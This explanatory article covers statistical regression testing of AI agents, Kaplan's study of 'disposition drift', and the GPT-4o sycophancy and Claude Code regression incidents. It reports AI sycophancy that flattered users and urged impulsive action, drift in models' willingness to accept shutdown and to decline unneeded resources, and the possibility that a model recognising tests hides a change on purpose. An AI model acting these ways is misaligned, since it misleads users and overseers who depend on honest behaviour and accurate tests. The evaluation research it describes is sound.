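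In a training example from Anthropic, an insurer's coding agent has a file of standing instructions, one of which forbids it to log full replies from the claims system. Someone deletes that line to shorten the file. The deletion looks safe because other software already keeps fields marked as personal data out of the logs.

The regression suite runs automatically whenever the instruction file changes. In one case, the agent has to add logging to the page that shows a claim's status, starting from the code as it was before a programmer did the same job. Without the deleted line, the agent logs the whole reply, including an unmarked text field that contains a customer's name and phone number. Four of the five checks pass, including the project's ordinary tests and its scan for marked personal data. The fifth check fails because the agent logged a reply, and this blocks the change until somebody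 restores the line.

Anthropic recommends that after each incident in real use, the responsible team write a test for it and keep the test permanently. A test suite built this way gets better at catching old faults that return, but not necessarily at catching new kinds.

One failed regression test normally means that something is broken in ordinary software, but an AI agent may fail a test by chance. If an agent has a 98% chance of passing each of 50 independent cases, it passes all 50 only 36% of the time. A rule that blocked every change after a single failure would therefore block most harmless changes. Rerunning a failed case several times on both the old and new versions takes little extra work and helps show whether the change made the agent worse. For rules that an agent must never break, such as not logging a customer's phone number, even one failure is worth investigating.

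### A worked example

Suppose the developer of the folder agent runs each version once on the same 200 cases. The old version passes 140 and the new one passes 152, a net gain of 12 cases, or 6 percentage points. The new version passes 18 cases that the old one failed and fails 6 that the old one passed.

The sign test calculates how likely a split at least that uneven would be if the change made no difference. Each of the 24 changed results would then be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like a coin toss. The chance of 18 or more heads in 24 tosses is 190,051 / 16,777,216, or about 1.1%. Counting equally uneven splits in the other direction doubles this to a p-value of about 0.02, which is significant at the usual 5% level. The calculation excludes the 176 cases with unchanged results.

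The number of changed results is not by itself evidence of improvement, because some results change even between runs of the same system. Kübler and colleagues compared a model with versions that used less precise arithmetic to save memory and computing time. One version gave different results from the original on 8.7% of the questions, with no detectable loss of accuracy. Another differed on 9.0%, but most of those changes were for the worse, and accuracy fell by a statistically significant 0.8 points.

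For the folder agent, the 95% interval for the gain runs from about 1 to 11 points, so the change probably helped, but perhaps only slightly. The developer also can't tell from single runs which of the 18 cases the change fixed, because some may have passed by luck. The six losses are worth reading closely, since they may have a common cause. If none of the six requests named a folder, for instance, the new instructions probably need an exception for such requests.

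A suite of 20 to 50 cases can detect only large effects. To reach the 5% level on a sign test, at least six results must change, and if only six do, they must all change in the same direction. With 40 cases, that is a gain of 15 percentage points. Anthropic argues that small suites are enough early in development because changes then tend to have large effects, and recommends larger suites for mature agents.

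### Trying many changes on the same cases

The p-value of 0.02 applies only if the developer tested just one change. A useless change that alters 24 results has a 1.1% chance of producing at least 18 gains. If the developer tries 20 such changes with independent results, the chance that at least one does this well is about 20%, and with 60 changes it is about 50%.

A simple correction divides the 5% level by the number of changes tested. With 20 changes, each needs a p-value below 0.0025, so 18 gains against 6 losses is no longer enough, and it would take 20 against 4. This correction still assumes that the developer designed every change without looking at earlier results on the same cases.

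*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) separates three ways in which reusing the same cases produces false improvements. Picking the best of several candidates favours those that scored well by luck, as with the best result on a leaderboard. Repeated testing makes it more likely that some change will appear to help by chance. If each new candidate builds on what worked before, the system gradually adapts to the particular cases. Dividing the 5% significance level among the tests addresses the first two problems but not adaptation.

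Researchers had a small language model try to improve a program that classifies land by its type of forest cover. In each of 200 rounds, the model proposed up to eight changes, and the researchers kept the one that scored highest on a fixed set of 2,000 examples if it beat the current version. They then checked every accepted change on 50,000 other examples and found that nearly 20% had not improved the program. Using 10,000 examples instead of 2,000 to select changes reduced this only to about 17%.

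Smaller sets of cases are worse at showing whether a change helped. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, let agents revise their own prompts, memory and workflows, using 200 cases to decide which revisions to keep. When the agents kept every revision that raised the score on those cases, an average of 46% of them brought no improvement on 300 held-out cases. Some of the held-out results must also be wrong, because 300 cases are too few to measure small differences reliably.

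Both teams propose stricter rules for accepting a change. Sun and colleagues tell the model only whether each change was accepted, not its score, which limits how much it can learn about the cases. They also require stronger evidence as the search goes on. No false improvements were accepted in their experiment. Gao and colleagues allow a small proportion of bad revisions, and they reduced the average proportion from 46% to 3%.

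The stricter rules did little to improve the final results, however. In the land experiment, the program gained about 7.0 points with or without them. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the average gain was 24.8 points with their rule and about 23.6 when the agents kept every change that raised the score. A developer who only wants a better system can therefore often accept some false improvements, as long as the real ones are larger. The stricter rules matter more to someone who wants to know whether a particular change worked, or who would otherwise have to maintain a long list of instructions, nearly half of which do nothing.

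### Why "no significant drop" does not show "no harm"

A developer often hopes to find no difference, for example when switching to cheaper hardware or checking that a fix broke nothing else. A regression suite with very few cases will almost never show a significant drop, even if the change does serious damage, so the absence of one doesn't establish that the change is harmless.

Suppose a change breaks 10 cases out of 400 and fixes 6, a net loss of 1 point. The sign test gives a p-value of 0.45, far from significant. The 90% interval for the effect runs from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 0.6, so the result is compatible with both no harm and a loss of more than 2 points.

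An equivalence test requires the developer to show that any difference is acceptably small, rather than assume so because none was detected. The developer sets the largest acceptable difference in advance, and the change passes only if the whole interval lies within that limit. The test uses a 90% interval because it checks each end separately at the 5% level. A developer worried only about harm can ignore the upper end. The change in this example passes with a limit of 3 points, but with a limit of 2 it fails and the developer needs more cases.

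If 1,600 cases gave the same proportions, the interval would run from a loss of 1.8 points to a loss of 0.2. The change would then pass the 2-point limit, even though it almost certainly does some harm. Whether that harm is acceptable depends on what the change achieves. A loss of 1 point may be a good trade for halving the cost, but not if the new failures involve medical emergencies.

Kaplan combines equivalence tests with two other checks to study "disposition drift", a change in a language model's general tendencies, such as its willingness to accept being shut down. Further training for an unrelated purpose can cause this drift. Kaplan tested two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, mainly on three sets of questions. One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, measured whether the model would turn down resources or influence its task didn't require.

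One check compares a system with itself. Every version answered all the questions twice, so any difference between its two sets of answers had to be noise. On the self-interest questions, the 95% interval for this difference excluded zero for 2 of the 40 versions, the number expected by chance. A much higher count would have meant that the margins of error were too narrow.

The other check is to make a change of known strength to a model and see whether the test detects it. Kaplan trained the models further on medical advice in which a chosen share of the answers, from none to all, was subtly harmful. The baseline was a model with the same amount of training on correct advice only. This baseline mattered because even correct advice lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 points, and in a comparison with the original model, that drop would have looked like an effect of the harmful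 advice.

Kaplan also used the noise to calculate the smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. On the self-interest questions, this was about 3 points for Qwen with step-by-step reasoning on, and between about 6.5 and 11 points for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off. Publishing this figure beside a finding of "no change" lets readers judge how large a drift the test could have missed.

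The results also show that an equivalence test can mislead when it covers only one setting. When 75% of the advice was harmful, Qwen with reasoning on gave the desired answer about as often as the version trained on correct advice, and the 90% interval for the difference lay within ±3 points. With reasoning off, the same model gave the desired answer 30 points less often. The equivalence result was accurate for the setting Kaplan tested first, but an operator who turned off reasoning to save money would have seen very different behaviour. Kaplan therefore recommends testing such models with reasoning on and off.

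An overall score can also hide harm to a single trait. In a preliminary test of seven traits, the share of desired answers fell by 2.6 points overall, well within the noise, but by about 18 points for self-interest. Because Kaplan had picked out self-interest for its large drop, the main study tested it with new questions, on which the drop was 12 points.

One solution is to track groups of related cases separately. *CASPER* (2026) describes a tool for this and cites Ma and colleagues, who argue that single cases are too erratic to show a regression in a language model and one overall score is too coarse. But testing more groups makes it more likely that at least one will drop by chance, so a drop in one group is best treated as a reason to run more cases of that kind.

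Kaplan did not solve the problem of models recognising tests. Two judge models rated the questions an average of 6 out of 7 for how much they resembled a test. The self-interest questions that looked most like tests showed no more or less drift than the others. This is reassuring about accidental drift, but it doesn't help much if a model deliberately hides a change.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

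Two developers have published accounts of harmful changes that got through their tests. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

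OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested the update before release. OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality, as well as safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users. It also ran an A/B test, a live trial that compares two versions of a product, with a small number of users. The automated results were generally good, and users in the trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released it.

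None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published principles for model behaviour discouraged it and the company had researchers working on related problems. The live trial was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added the same kind of rating to the model's training. A model that learns to please users from such ratings should be expected to do well in a trial that uses them.

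OpenAI had tested several parts of the update separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the part of the training that had limited sycophancy. If so, even perfect before-and-after tests of each part wouldn't have been enough, and the combined update needed its own test for sycophancy.

Early use and user feedback revealed the problem within two days of the full release. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would consider blocking a release over behavioural problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the evidence was qualitative and the live trial looked good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early.

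### The Claude Code regressions of spring 2026

Three separate changes made Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, worse in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates.

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Results of testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Slightly worse answers, much shorter waits on most tasks |
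| Removal of old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March | 10 April | No fault found |
| Instruction to keep replies short | 16 April | 20 April | No regressions found in several weeks |

Lowering the reasoning effort was an error of judgement rather than a failure of testing, because no set of test cases could have shown whether users preferred faster answers or better ones. Anthropic knew answers would be slightly worse and thought users would prefer the speed. Users told the company they wanted the better answers by default and would choose less effort themselves for simple tasks.

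The change that removed old reasoning had a bug. Claude Code was supposed to discard its earlier reasoning once, when a user returned after a long break. Instead, it discarded its reasoning on every later turn as well, so it became forgetful and repeated itself. The change had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, a condition that tests can easily miss if they start from a clean environment. Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug from staff who tried to reproduce it, and finding the cause took more than a week.

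The instruction about short replies shows how a targeted change can have a side effect. Claude Opus 4.7, released the same day as the instruction, tended to write too much, so the instruction limited it to 25 words between actions and usually 100 in its final reply. This would have been a success if length were the only measure. Anthropic also checked for other damage and initially found none. It later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6.

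Anthropic gives no margin of error for that drop, and a single bad result among many tests could be luck, though this is less likely because the drop appeared in both models. A narrower suite could easily have missed an effect of this size. With 200 cases and 24 changed results, as in the worked example, a 3-point drop is only about 1.2 standard errors.

Anthropic found all three problems through user reports, but slowly. It began investigating in early March and at first couldn't tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's instructions, and to test the effect of each line. It will gradually release any changes that might make the agent less capable, and more of its staff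 will use the exact public version.

### Test cases, live trials and monitoring

Developers can learn about a change from test cases, a live trial, or monitoring the product after release. Each method involves a different comparison.

| Method | What it compares | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | Both versions on the same cases | Quick, repeatable and harmless to users | Misses behaviour that no case covers |
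| Live trial | Both versions, with different users assigned at random | Measures results for real users | Slow, and limited to the outcomes it records |
| Monitoring and user reports | The product before and after release | Can reveal faults that nobody expected | Users meet the fault first, and its cause may be unclear |

Test cases can detect a small effect on a known behaviour far more efficiently than a live trial. If 80% of sessions succeed and a change lowers this by 1 percentage point, a live trial needs about 25,000 sessions with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss, because different users bring different tasks. A paired test, which runs both versions on the same cases, needs about 3,100 cases for the same chance if 4% of results change. However, those cases have to exercise the behaviour that got worse, while a live trial includes whatever its users ask for.

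Random assignment is the main advantage of a live trial over monitoring. If complaints rise after a release, the cause might be the change, another change made the same week, or a news story that prompted more people to complain. In a live trial, these other influences affect both groups of users equally. Anthropic might have separated its three regressions sooner if it had kept a small, randomly chosen group of users on the old version throughout. Even then, it would have had to measure the right outcome, which OpenAI did not do in its trial of GPT-4o.

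Monitoring depends least on anyone having anticipated the problem, and user feedback helped expose it in both incidents. But user reports are a poor measure of how common a fault is, because most people never report one and those who do tend to have serious problems. Anthropic's guide also recommends regularly sampling session records. A report becomes much more useful once someone turns it into a test case that the current version fails, because the developer can then try any proposed fix on that case before more users encounter the fault.
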